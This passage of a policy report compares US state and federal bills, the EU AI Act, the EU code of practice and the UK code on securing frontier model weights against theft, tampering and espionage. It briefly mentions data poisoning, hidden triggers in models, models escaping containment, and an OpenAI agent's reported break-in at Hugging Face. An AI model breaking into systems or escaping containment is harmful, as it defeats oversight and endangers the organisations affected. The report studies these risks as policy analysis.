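The Pentagon's rules bind only companies that sell it AI. A second approach, which began in California, applies to any company that trains a powerful enough model. The company must write, publish and follow its own security plan. New York and Illinois have taken up the idea, and the European Union has its own cybersecurity duties. The main federal version is the FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 House bill that would add licensed auditors and minimum requirements set by the government.

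### SB 1047 and the dispute over open-weight models

California's first attempt, SB 1047, dealt with foreign spies more directly than the laws that followed. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in 2024, and it covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have needed reasonable protections against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification, "including from advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors". Advanced persistent threats are patient, often state-backed intruders. CMMC's Level 3 was meant to counter them, and they are roughly the attackers that RAND's SL4 and SL5 should stop.

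A developer whose weights were stolen by a spy would not automatically have broken the law. It could have argued that its protections were reasonable and cited RAND's assessment that no company could yet stop a top-priority state operation. But it would have had to plan for attacks by states as well as criminals. From 2026, an outside auditor would also have checked each developer's compliance every year.

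The fiercest argument was about open-weight models. A developer that publishes weights can't recall them or stop others from retraining a copy to remove its safeguards. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and to guard against dangerous modifications. Opponents, including Meta, feared that companies would stop releasing weights because they might be held responsible for what others did with them, and that this would hurt the academics and start-ups who build on free models. Supporters thought developers should take more care before releasing weights because a release can't be undone.

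Legislators narrowed the bill in response. The shutdown duty would have covered only copies the developer controlled, and anyone who spent more than $10 million retraining a model would have become responsible for the result. This didn't satisfy the opponents, because most harmful retraining costs far less.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

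### What California, New York and Illinois ask for

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, has been in force since January 2026. It avoids the dispute over open weights by covering only unreleased ones. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes, among other things, how it protects those weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This wording covers both tampering and theft, whether by employees or hackers. The company must follow the framework it publishes, but SB 53 sets no required level of security and doesn't mention states or sophisticated attackers.

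New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025 with wording closer to SB 1047. That version required developers to describe reasonable protections against misuse or unauthorised access, "including by sophisticated actors". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Illinois's legislature passed SB 315 in 2026, and the bill was still awaiting the governor's signature in June.

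The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares the three state measures with a federal draft from the same month, the Great American AI Act. All four call for a published plan covering the security of model weights. They differ more in what happens after an incident and who checks the plan.

| | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Must the incident cause harm? | Outside audit | Maximum penalty |
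|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | Yes, in cases of stolen weights | None | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | Yes, in cases of stolen weights | None | $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours | Yes, in cases of stolen weights | Required | $3 million for repeat violations |
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | 15 days | No | Every six months, by a licensed organisation | $1 million per violation per day |
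| FRONTIER Act (July bill) | 72 hours | No | Annual, plus six-monthly assessments of the largest developers | $1 million per violation per day |

The harm condition makes the state laws much less effective against espionage. In California, stolen weights count as a "critical safety incident" only if the theft leads to death or bodily injury. A foreign intelligence service that copied a model and quietly used it for research might never cause a traceable injury, in which case the developer would not have to report the theft.

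### What developers have put in their plans

Each developer decides what its plan promises, so the promises vary widely. Anthropic and Google DeepMind make some of their security goals depend on what rivals do. In its 2025 framework, xAI aimed to keep its models from "a motivated non-state actor", which leaves out foreign adversaries. Meta promised in its framework that year to protect its most dangerous models from theft as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable".

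A company could keep any of these promises and still lose its weights to a foreign state. Meta's promise is especially hard to break because it depends on what is commercially practicable for the company, and Meta is best placed to judge that.

An early accusation under SB 53 also depended on how a plan was worded. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, and conceded that the framework was ambiguous on this point. The complaint did not involve theft, but a dispute over weight security could easily involve the same kind of ambiguity. Vague plans are safer for a company because a prosecutor can more easily check a specific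 promise, such as letting no more than 20 people copy the weights.

### Who the FRONTIER Act would cover

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act in June. In July they rewrote its rules for frontier models and, with four colleagues, introduced them as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill's requirements depend on a developer's size.

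| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier | Also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Also publish and follow a plan, pay for an annual audit, and register with the government |
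| Very large frontier | Also has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Also undergo continuing assessment by a licensed organisation |

A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would take more than 3,000 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so only companies with many thousands of chips will cross that threshold.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) had earlier exempted any developer with revenue of $50 million or less in the previous year, so a laboratory with rich investors and no products could have trained frontier models without any obligations under the act. The July bill would require such a laboratory to report thefts, but however much the laboratory spent, it wouldn't have to write a security plan until it also had enough revenue.

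The bill lets the government raise its thresholds, including the 10²⁶ line for computing power, but not lower them, even though officials must take account of more efficient training. If efficiency keeps doubling every eight months or so, a developer could match a 10²⁶ model two years later with an eighth of the computing power, and have no duties under the bill. Congress would have to amend the law to cover that developer, whose weights might be just as useful to a foreign state and much easier to steal.

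### What the plan must cover

The plan must address nine subjects, including "cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". This wording is nearly the same as California's, and it also names no attacker. It doesn't mention training methods, poisoned data or distillation.

The June draft covered these dangers more fully, with provisions that are not in the July bill. It would have directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests AI models, to help write voluntary guidelines on the same seven threats that section 1512 lists for the Pentagon, including tampering and model extraction. It also called for tools against data poisoning by "a foreign competitor" and a report on the security of weights and data centres.

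Unlike SB 53, the FRONTIER Act would require a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to issue minimum requirements for the plans, covering all nine subjects, within 180 days of enactment and to review them every year. The bill doesn't specify how demanding the requirements should be. The Under Secretary could require every large developer to design its defences against foreign intelligence services, or could accept any plan with a few paragraphs on cybersecurity.

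The published version may reveal little about security. Developers may black out passages to protect their cybersecurity, trade secrets or national security, as long as they explain why and send the Under Secretary the full text. This is sensible, because a detailed account of a company's defences would help a spy get past them. But customers and journalists then can't easily compare how well companies guard their weights, which weakens public pressure, one of the main reasons to make companies publish plans.

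### Two kinds of outside check

Each year, an auditor checks whether a large developer has "substantially complied" with its own plan. The auditor must have experience with experts in frontier model safety, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

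For the largest developers, the bill adds a second check by an "independent verification organization" (IVO), which judges whether the company's plan and practices are good enough and whether the company follows them. To get a licence, an IVO must show the Under Secretary that it is independent of the AI industry and explain how it will assess developers, who will do the work and how its methods will keep up with the technology.

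An IVO reports to the developer and the government at the same time, at least every six months. If it learns that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it must report this within seven days. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a theft.

When an IVO recommends a correction, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or plans to do about it. The IVO then has a week to assess whether that is enough, and the government receives its opinion. The bill does not impose a fine simply for rejecting a recommendation. The Under Secretary must write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, and much of an IVO's influence over a developer that resists its recommendations would depend on those rules.

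IVOs also apply an unusual standard. They must consider whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its "catastrophic risk", which means the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that helps with certain weapons, escapes control, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight. The definition includes risks from how a developer stores a model, so an IVO could object to a badly guarded server if a thief might use the weights to build a biological or cyber weapon.

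But a foreign state might use a stolen model to analyse intercepted messages or speed up its own AI research. Such a theft could greatly damage national security without counting as a catastrophic risk under the bill. The bill also weighs risks against benefits, so a developer could argue that a more useful model justifies a greater chance of theft, even though its usefulness also makes it a better target.

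The largest developers would not have to hire an IVO for these assessments until a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one with room for clients, and the licensing rules alone could take six months. The bill sets no deadline for the first licence, so if no suitable organisation applied, the requirement would never take effect.

### Reports, fines and emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act's strongest provisions on theft are its rules on incident reports. Every frontier developer would have to report any unauthorised access to its weights, any change to them and any theft, whether or not anyone got hurt. The 72-hour reporting deadline runs from when the company "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, which is clearer than the discovery rule in the Banks-Gillibrand bill. If an analyst saw on Monday that someone had copied a huge file to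 an unknown address, the 72 hours would probably start then, even if the company wasn't certain of a theft until Thursday.

The rule also applies to developers that don't sell to the Pentagon. But it wouldn't cover the papers that Linwei Ding took from Google, because they weren't weights. It also probably wouldn't cover a rival that copied a model using its answers, or the outsiders who used Mythos Preview through a contractor's login, since neither gets access to the weights.

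State attorneys general could ask to receive the reports as well. That would give states some part in enforcement, but it would put details of thefts and weaknesses in as many as 50 more offices, each of which a foreign intelligence service could try to hack.

The fine for breaking these rules is up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a report filed 30 days late could cost $30 million. A developer with several billion dollars in revenue could afford that, and might worry more about a court order or the publicity.

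The most severe power would belong to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", even if the developer used it only internally. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a renewable final order 90 days. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

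The Secretary can make an order depend on "specified safeguards or security measures", and so could tell a developer to stop running a dangerous model until it had moved the weights to an isolated network. The power would be nearly useless after a theft, because an order could make the developer switch off its own copy, but a foreign state would keep running the stolen one. An order also could not recall open weights, so the Secretary would have to act before the developer published them. The bill treats publishing the weights as a substantial change to the model if doing so calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, and the developer must then publish a report by the time of release.

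### Which state laws the bill would override

In November 2025 President Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Congress has been reluctant to override the states without offering something in return. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

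The June draft offered federal rules for frontier developers in exchange for a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models. The July bill bans less but has no end date. States could no longer impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas:

- disclosure of how they manage catastrophic risks
- outside audits related to those risks
- reports to government about incidents, including stolen weights

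These are the central duties in SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, and the sponsors' summary of the bill lists all three among the laws it would override. California might still argue in court that the word "new" doesn't cover a law in force since January 2026. The bill would not override laws that protect children, laws that apply to all businesses, or states' rules for the AI they buy. California's whistleblower protections would probably survive as well, because they fall outside the three areas. That matters because the sponsors dropped the June draft's whistleblower protections from the July bill.

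The ban doesn't clearly cover a state law that only required developers to secure their weights against foreign spies, because such a law wouldn't call for disclosures, audits or reports. But the state would struggle to enforce that law, because it couldn't require outside audits or make companies report thefts.

The bill's timing is also a problem. The ban would take effect as soon as the bill became law, but developers would have a year to publish their federal plans, and the government would have 180 days to set up a way to receive incident reports. In the meantime, there might be no law requiring a plan. Most companies would probably leave their existing plans online, but nobody could fine them for ignoring those plans.

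### Would a weak plan be enough?

Suppose a developer published a plan that promised strong passwords, annual training and a list of everyone able to copy the weights, and the list had 400 names. RAND's SL3 allows at most 20. The developer could follow this plan without facing action from the attorney general under SB 53. An auditor who only compared the company's practice with its plan would also give it a good report, despite the 400 names.

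The FRONTIER Act is stronger because the Under Secretary could make such a plan illegal, and an IVO could call it inadequate if the developer were among the largest. For developers in the middle tier, only the minimum requirements could rule it out. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and a sponsor, defends this targeting in the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), praising the bill for avoiding "one-size-fits-all mandates" and leaving smaller innovators free to build. But companies in the middle tier spend at least $1 billion on AI over three years and can surely afford more than passwords and training.

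A better argument for letting companies write the plans is that experts still disagree about which defences would stop a state. A developer can quickly change its plan if a measure doesn't work, whereas amending a statute might take years. But developers have the same reasons to underspend on security when they write their own plans as when they decide whether to follow NSA guidance.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, argued against company-written rules in a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September. They wrote that AI laboratories "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety", and asked for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent evaluations, and no override of stronger state laws. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act,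 signed as an individual.

The letter concerned a future Senate bill and didn't mention the FRONTIER Act, which would meet some of these demands. The act's audits are mandatory and its minimum requirements would be binding, though their strictness would depend on one official appointed by the Secretary of Commerce. The act would clearly fail the demand on state laws, because it would override them. For stolen weights, however, it would replace weaker duties with stronger ones, since the state laws don't require a developer to report a theft that injures nobody. The override would do more harm later if California wanted stricter rules than the federal ones and couldn't adopt them.

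A short amendment could add the critics' first demand to the FRONTIER Act. Congress could tell the Under Secretary that the minimum requirements must aim to protect the most capable models from foreign states, and leave the technical details to the regulations. Section 1513 already does much the same for the Pentagon.

### Can a company choose its own auditor?

An auditor that displeases a client may lose the client. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while earning large fees from it, and Congress responded in 2002 by creating a board to inspect auditors. Contractors also hire their own assessors under the Pentagon's CMMC scheme. The danger may be greater with frontier AI because so few companies are large enough to need an IVO. An IVO with only two clients could lose half its income if one left.

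The FRONTIER Act is meant to make a lenient assessment riskier for an IVO than a harsh one. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if a model it verified turns out to lack acceptable protection, unless the IVO identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. An IVO that saw 400 people with access to the weights would therefore want its objection on record, and might recommend more than necessary to be safe.

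Other parts of the bill weaken this incentive. An IVO couldn't be sued over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Without some protection, few organisations might take the work, since damages from one disaster could bankrupt them. But a careless IVO would risk little more than losing its licence. The ban on paying by results applies only to the annual audits, so the Under Secretary would have to deal with payment of IVOs in the rules on conflicts of interest.

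Independent auditors could be hard to find, because many of the people who know how to protect model weights have worked for AI developers or sold services to them. If the Under Secretary excluded them all, the remaining auditors might not recognise a weak defence. The bill requires GAO to report every year on whether there are enough IVOs and whether they are truly independent. Congress could go further and let the government assign an IVO to each developer, paid from a common fee. The bill already charges large developers a registration fee, which offers a partial precedent.

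Spies could also exploit the auditors, who have a right to see systems, staff and unredacted records at the companies that foreign states most want to steal from. In an annual audit, the developer may forbid copying and note-taking and require auditors to work on its premises, expressly to protect cybersecurity and national security. For IVOs, the bill allows only restrictions "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. Weights are trade secrets, so a developer could probably stop an IVO from copying them, but it is strange that the more intrusive check has less explicit protection. The final text should let developers place at least the same restrictions on IVOs.

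### Where the bill stands

The sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, days after news of the OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face. One sponsor, the Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, proposes adding explicit guidelines on containment, the measures that keep a model inside its test environment (Defense One, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill assumes that outside assessors will look at containment but doesn't prescribe methods. Such guidelines could also help prevent theft, since a barrier that stops a model from sending data out may stop a spy from doing so.

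Subramanyam hoped that a committee would vote on the bill in September. LegiScan's record of the bill, *US HB9925* (2026), showed no action by 9 September beyond its referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. Eleven other AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

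The Senate may prefer a bill of its own. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reports that people following the talks thought only a proposal by Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader, had a chance before 2027. Its text wasn't public yet. Cruz described it as a bill about "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", which might or might not include the theft of weights.

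## The European Union's cybersecurity duties for AI models

The EU AI Act already requires AI developers to secure their models and lets officials fine those that don't, whereas the FRONTIER Act may never pass. The EU law applies to any company that puts a covered model or system on the European market, wherever its offices and servers are. Unlike section 1513, it doesn't depend on a government contract, so a developer that turned down military work would still have to comply.

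The EU AI Act contains two cybersecurity duties, neither of which mentions foreign states. Article 15 covers AI systems in sensitive uses, such as hiring and border control, and deals mainly with tampering. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, including the ones whose weights a foreign state would most like to steal.

### Article 15 and attacks on high-risk systems

The act lists certain systems as "high-risk" because their mistakes could seriously harm people's safety or rights. They include AI that helps run power and water networks, ranks job applicants or identifies people from their faces, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The maker must design the system to withstand outsiders who try to change how it behaves by exploiting its weaknesses. Where appropriate, its defences must deal with:

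- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which means tampering with a ready-made component used in training
- adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to cause a mistake
- confidentiality attacks, which extract private information
- flaws in the model

A foreign agent on a watch list could get past a border agency's face recognition by wearing glasses with a printed pattern that makes the software misidentify the wearer. A law against hacking might not apply, because the agent hasn't broken into a computer. But the software's maker would probably have breached Article 15 if it had never tested for such tricks. Theft of a system fits the article less well, because copying a system doesn't change its behaviour, so the theft would have to count as a confidentiality attack.

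Article 15 is not yet in force. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for most high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and for those built into regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). National authorities will do much of the enforcement, and many countries are behind. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the European Commission, the EU's executive, which office would serve as their contact point.

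### Which models Article 55 covers

Article 55 has applied since August 2025. It requires developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*. Systemic risks come from the abilities of the most advanced models and could affect the European market or society on a large scale.

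The act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can decide that a model below the threshold also poses such a risk. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold, whereas officials could only raise the FRONTIER Act's. The EU is therefore better placed to keep up as training becomes more efficient.

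The act's preamble describes protection against theft, accidental leaks and unauthorised access, and suggests securing algorithms and datasets as well as weights and servers. A preamble doesn't bind companies by itself, but courts use it to interpret the articles. The preamble gives the Commission some basis for asking about training methods, which the FRONTIER Act's security plans leave out.

The law is less clear about models that a company doesn't release. The act generally doesn't apply to research and development before a model goes on the market. A developer that used its strongest model only for internal research could argue that Article 55 never applied to that model, even though it might be the one a foreign state wants most.

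### The attackers a developer must plan for

The act doesn't define "adequate". The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary code that independent experts wrote for the Commission, gives the most detailed guidance on what it means. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the code's safety and security chapter. The Commission and the member states' AI Board have accepted the code as a way for companies to show they comply with the act.

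A company that signs the code must set a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its defences should stop. These must include insiders, outside attackers who don't work for a state, and any "other expected threat actors". The code defines the outside attackers almost exactly as RAND defines the criminals that SL3 should stop, with the budget in euros instead of dollars.

Earlier drafts of the code used RAND's scale explicitly. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) named SL3 because commenters on the first draft wanted something more concrete. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) kept that level and mentioned higher ones.

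| | Second draft | Third draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | RAND's SL3 | At least SL3 or equivalent | Insiders and SL3-type criminals, without the label |
| Foreign states | SL4 or above encouraged if the company expects them | SL4 and SL5 given as examples of higher goals | Covered only if the company expects them |
| Unreleased research methods | Covered | Covered | Not in the list of protective measures |

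The final chapter mentions RAND's report only once, as an example of guidance that a company can compare its defences with. Industry had lobbied against the third draft in general. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, criticised provisions as "overly complex, inflexible, beyond AI Act requirements".

The word "expected" could still extend the code's coverage to foreign states. After the NSA's December warning about foreign intelligence services, a leading developer could hardly claim not to expect them. Anthropic would find that claim especially hard to make, since its own policy recommends SL4 for the industry's most dangerous models. But a company that expects state hackers still chooses its own measures against them, and the code has no separate list of such measures.

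### What the listed measures leave open

The code lists specific measures for all signatories, most of them standard practice in a well-run security team.

| Area | Measures | What the code leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stored weights | A register of every copy, alerts if someone copies weights to an unmanaged device, strong encryption | Whether weights need dedicated machines |
| Weights in use | Confidential computing "as appropriate", limits on the rate of output | How tight the limits should be |
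| Access | Multi-factor login, a review of permissions at least every six months, fewer people with direct access | How many people are too many |
| Insiders | Background checks, training, periodic tests of staff integrity | How deep the checks should go |
| Tampering | Checks of training data for signs of interference | How reliable the checks must be |

A company may replace a measure with another that achieves the same objective if it justifies the change to the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. This is a sensible way to keep the list current. The lack of numerical limits is a bigger weakness, because a signatory could cut the number of people able to copy the weights from 500 to 400, still far above RAND's limit for SL3, and say that it had limited access.

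The drafters also weakened outside review. The second draft called for frequent security reviews by an accredited third party. The final code requires independent reviews only if the company's own expertise is inadequate, and then only "as appropriate". A company with a poor security team may not realise that it needs help. Signatories must also have people attack their systems as a test, but these can be employees.

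Signatories don't have to apply any of these measures to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This exemption makes sense for theft, because a spy would gain little by stealing a model worse than a free one, but it makes less sense for tampering. A hidden trigger in an older model that a bank still uses could do just as much damage after a better open-weight model comes out.

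The code is stronger on reporting. A signatory must report the theft of weights to the AI Office within five days of learning of it or having good reason to suspect it. This duty applies even if nobody was hurt, unlike the one in California's SB 53. The signatory must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. The reporting duty probably doesn't cover distillation, because the copier takes the model's answers and nothing from its secure storage.

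### Who signed the code

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code restricts innovation, according to Kroet (2025). The large Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, aren't on the list.

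Although Meta refused to sign, it must still show that its protection is adequate under Article 55, but without the legal certainty that signatories get, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) explains. Meta's 2025 promise to protect its most dangerous models as far as was "commercially practicable" could cause it trouble because Article 55 makes no exception for protection that costs too much.

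xAI's position is odder. Its 2025 framework aimed to stop a "motivated non-state actor", which is close to the code's minimum for outside attackers. It could meet that part of the code without planning for foreign intelligence services, unless the AI Office insisted that xAI should expect them.

### What the AI Office can do, and what it has done

For the first year, the AI Office could only talk to developers about Article 55. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, examine models and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. A single breach would have to last well over a year to incur daily fines of that total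 under the FRONTIER Act.

The Office can also make a company restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Like the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, these measures can't recover stolen weights, but the threat of losing European customers could persuade a company to improve its security before a theft.

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with developers as the AI Office's preferred method, with formal powers such as fines reserved for cases where talks fail. Even so, the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for developers of the most capable models. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* adds that the Office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. An engineer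 at a frontier developer can now report poorly secured model weights to a regulator with the power to act, without waiting for Congress to pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

In September, in response to a question about OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to "get their house in order" and said that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. No fine for weak protection of a model appears to have become public by early December.

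The July break-in at Hugging Face also raised doubts about reporting. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post. The code's five-day rule covers serious cyberattacks by a model as well as stolen weights. If Benifei is right, either OpenAI's announcement came before its report or the rule didn't work as intended. The Office may also have received a confidential report that Benifei didn't know about.

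Staffing may limit how closely the Office can check developers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the new powers began. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The Commission has been hiring. Only a few companies make models that Article 55 covers, so 36 people with the right skills could examine each company's security in some depth. But they also have to judge biological, cyber and other risks.

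### Is "adequate" too vague to enforce?

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) finds legal shortcomings in the cybersecurity wording of both articles. Article 55's wording could leave a company unsure whether it had done enough, even after spending heavily on security. If a foreign state then stole the company's model weights and the AI Office fined the company, it could argue in court that nobody had told it to prepare for that kind of attack.

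The usual European remedy is a harmonised standard, a detailed technical document that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. Under Article 55, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, developers can rely on the code of practice until such a standard exists. The standards for high-risk systems have taken longer than planned, which is one reason for the delay to Article 15. In November 2025, the Commission originally proposed tying the new start date to when the standards were ready.

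The vague wording also has an advantage, because "adequate" can come to require more security without a new vote in the European Parliament. An act that required SL3 by name would have fixed in law a level that doesn't stop states. Under the code's own terms, following it isn't conclusive proof of compliance, so the AI Office could ask for more.

In practice, the Office would struggle to penalise a company that had met a code the Commission has endorsed. It would be better to settle what "adequate" means before a theft. The Office could publish guidance saying that developers of the most capable models should expect attacks by foreign states, and the next version of the code could add measures against such attacks. Companies would then know what was expected of them, and a court would have a definite standard to apply.

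### Can a civilian regulator judge defences against spies?

The AI Office has no intelligence service of its own, and the EU's treaties leave national security to the member countries. The Office lacks the kind of intelligence that the NSA has, so it could approve a developer's defences without realising that an adversary had already found a way around them.

But inspectors can see many important weaknesses without secret intelligence. They don't need to know which country is attacking to see that hundreds of people can copy the weights, or that the server holding them is connected to the internet. The Office can also ask national cybersecurity agencies, such as France's ANSSI and Germany's BSI, for advice. Warnings about current operations can come from intelligence agencies instead.

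A harder problem is that most leading developers are American. The code requires them to give the Office an unredacted account of their defences, except where national security law requires redactions. A developer that based some of its defences on classified NSA advice might have to leave them out, and those could be the ones meant to stop foreign states. The accounts the Office does receive would also make it a target for spies, just as disclosures under the Banks-Gillibrand bill would make the Pentagon one.

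### The UK's voluntary code

The United Kingdom has chosen a lighter approach. In January 2025 its government published a voluntary code for the cybersecurity of AI. The code's 13 principles include designing systems securely, tracking and protecting assets, securing the supply chain, testing, monitoring, and disposing of old data and models safely. ETSI, a European standards body, based a technical specification on the code, and later a European standard, EN 304 223.

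The British code applies to frontier developers and to ordinary businesses that build or run AI systems. Most of these businesses are far below the AI Act's computing threshold. The code is useful to a company that wants to avoid poisoned data or a chatbot that leaks data but doesn't know where to begin. However, it doesn't specify how capable an attacker companies should defend against, and no regulator can fine a company for ignoring it.

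The ETSI standard could have more influence than the code, because customers anywhere can write it into contracts. But it isn't a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so a frontier developer that followed it would still have to convince the AI Office that its protection was adequate.

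## Government testing before release: the American AI Security Act and the voluntary alternative

The EU's AI Office can examine a model that is already on the market, but by then a foreign hacker with an ordinary account may be using it. Several American proposals would have the government test models before release. They aim mainly to protect the public from misuse and would do little to prevent theft. They could make theft slightly easier by giving more people access to the model.

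The American AI Security Act would require government testing of AI models before release. The Trump administration prefers voluntary testing, although its use of export law forced two Anthropic models offline in June 2026.

### What the American AI Security Act would require

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the bill on 18 September 2026. According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful models to give the NSA full access before release. The NSA would test whether a model could help carry out cyberattacks or develop chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

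A useful test has to measure both what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. For cyberattacks, testers can put the model in a simulated company network and see how far it gets. Testing whether a model can help build weapons is harder, because testers can't let it help build a real one. They can instead ask specialists to judge its answers, or compare how well novices do on harmless stand-in tasks with and without its help.

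The safeguards matter most against an adversary who uses the model through a paid account, and much less against one who steals the weights and can then remove the safeguards. Full access would let the NSA switch the safeguards off and test what the model could do for a thief.

Mills describes a compulsory review but no power to block a model that performs badly. If the NSA could only give advice, a company could release a model even after the review found that it can hack into power stations. If the company needed the NSA's approval, the bill would create a licence, and Congress would have to decide what counts as failure, how long the NSA may take and where a company can appeal. Congress could also leave testing to the NSA and rely on the emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act to stop a release.

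Rep. Josh Gottheimer, the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee that oversees the NSA, said in his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026) that the administration's voluntary approach "lacks real teeth". He wanted companies to share dangerous models with critical infrastructure operators as well as the government, so that a water company, for instance, could find out what a new model can do to its systems before attackers do.

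An earlier bill, by Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would place compulsory testing under the Energy Department. The department is a sensible choice for testing related to weapons because it runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* compares the bill with a milder proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who urged Congress to make developers disclose their testing methods and publish plans for reducing risks before release.

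### Warner's bill and the AI Risk Board

Senator Warner's July 2026 bill sets out a more detailed procedure. The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would require a company to give the NSA's AI Security Center access to a frontier model, including its weights and the software needed to run them, at least 21 days before putting the model on the market.

The bill defines a frontier model as one that performs well, or could after modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health and safety. This definition targets dangerous models better than a computing threshold would, since it would cover a small model that is unusually good at hacking. But a company may not know how dangerous a model is until someone has tested it, whereas it can count its computing operations in advance.

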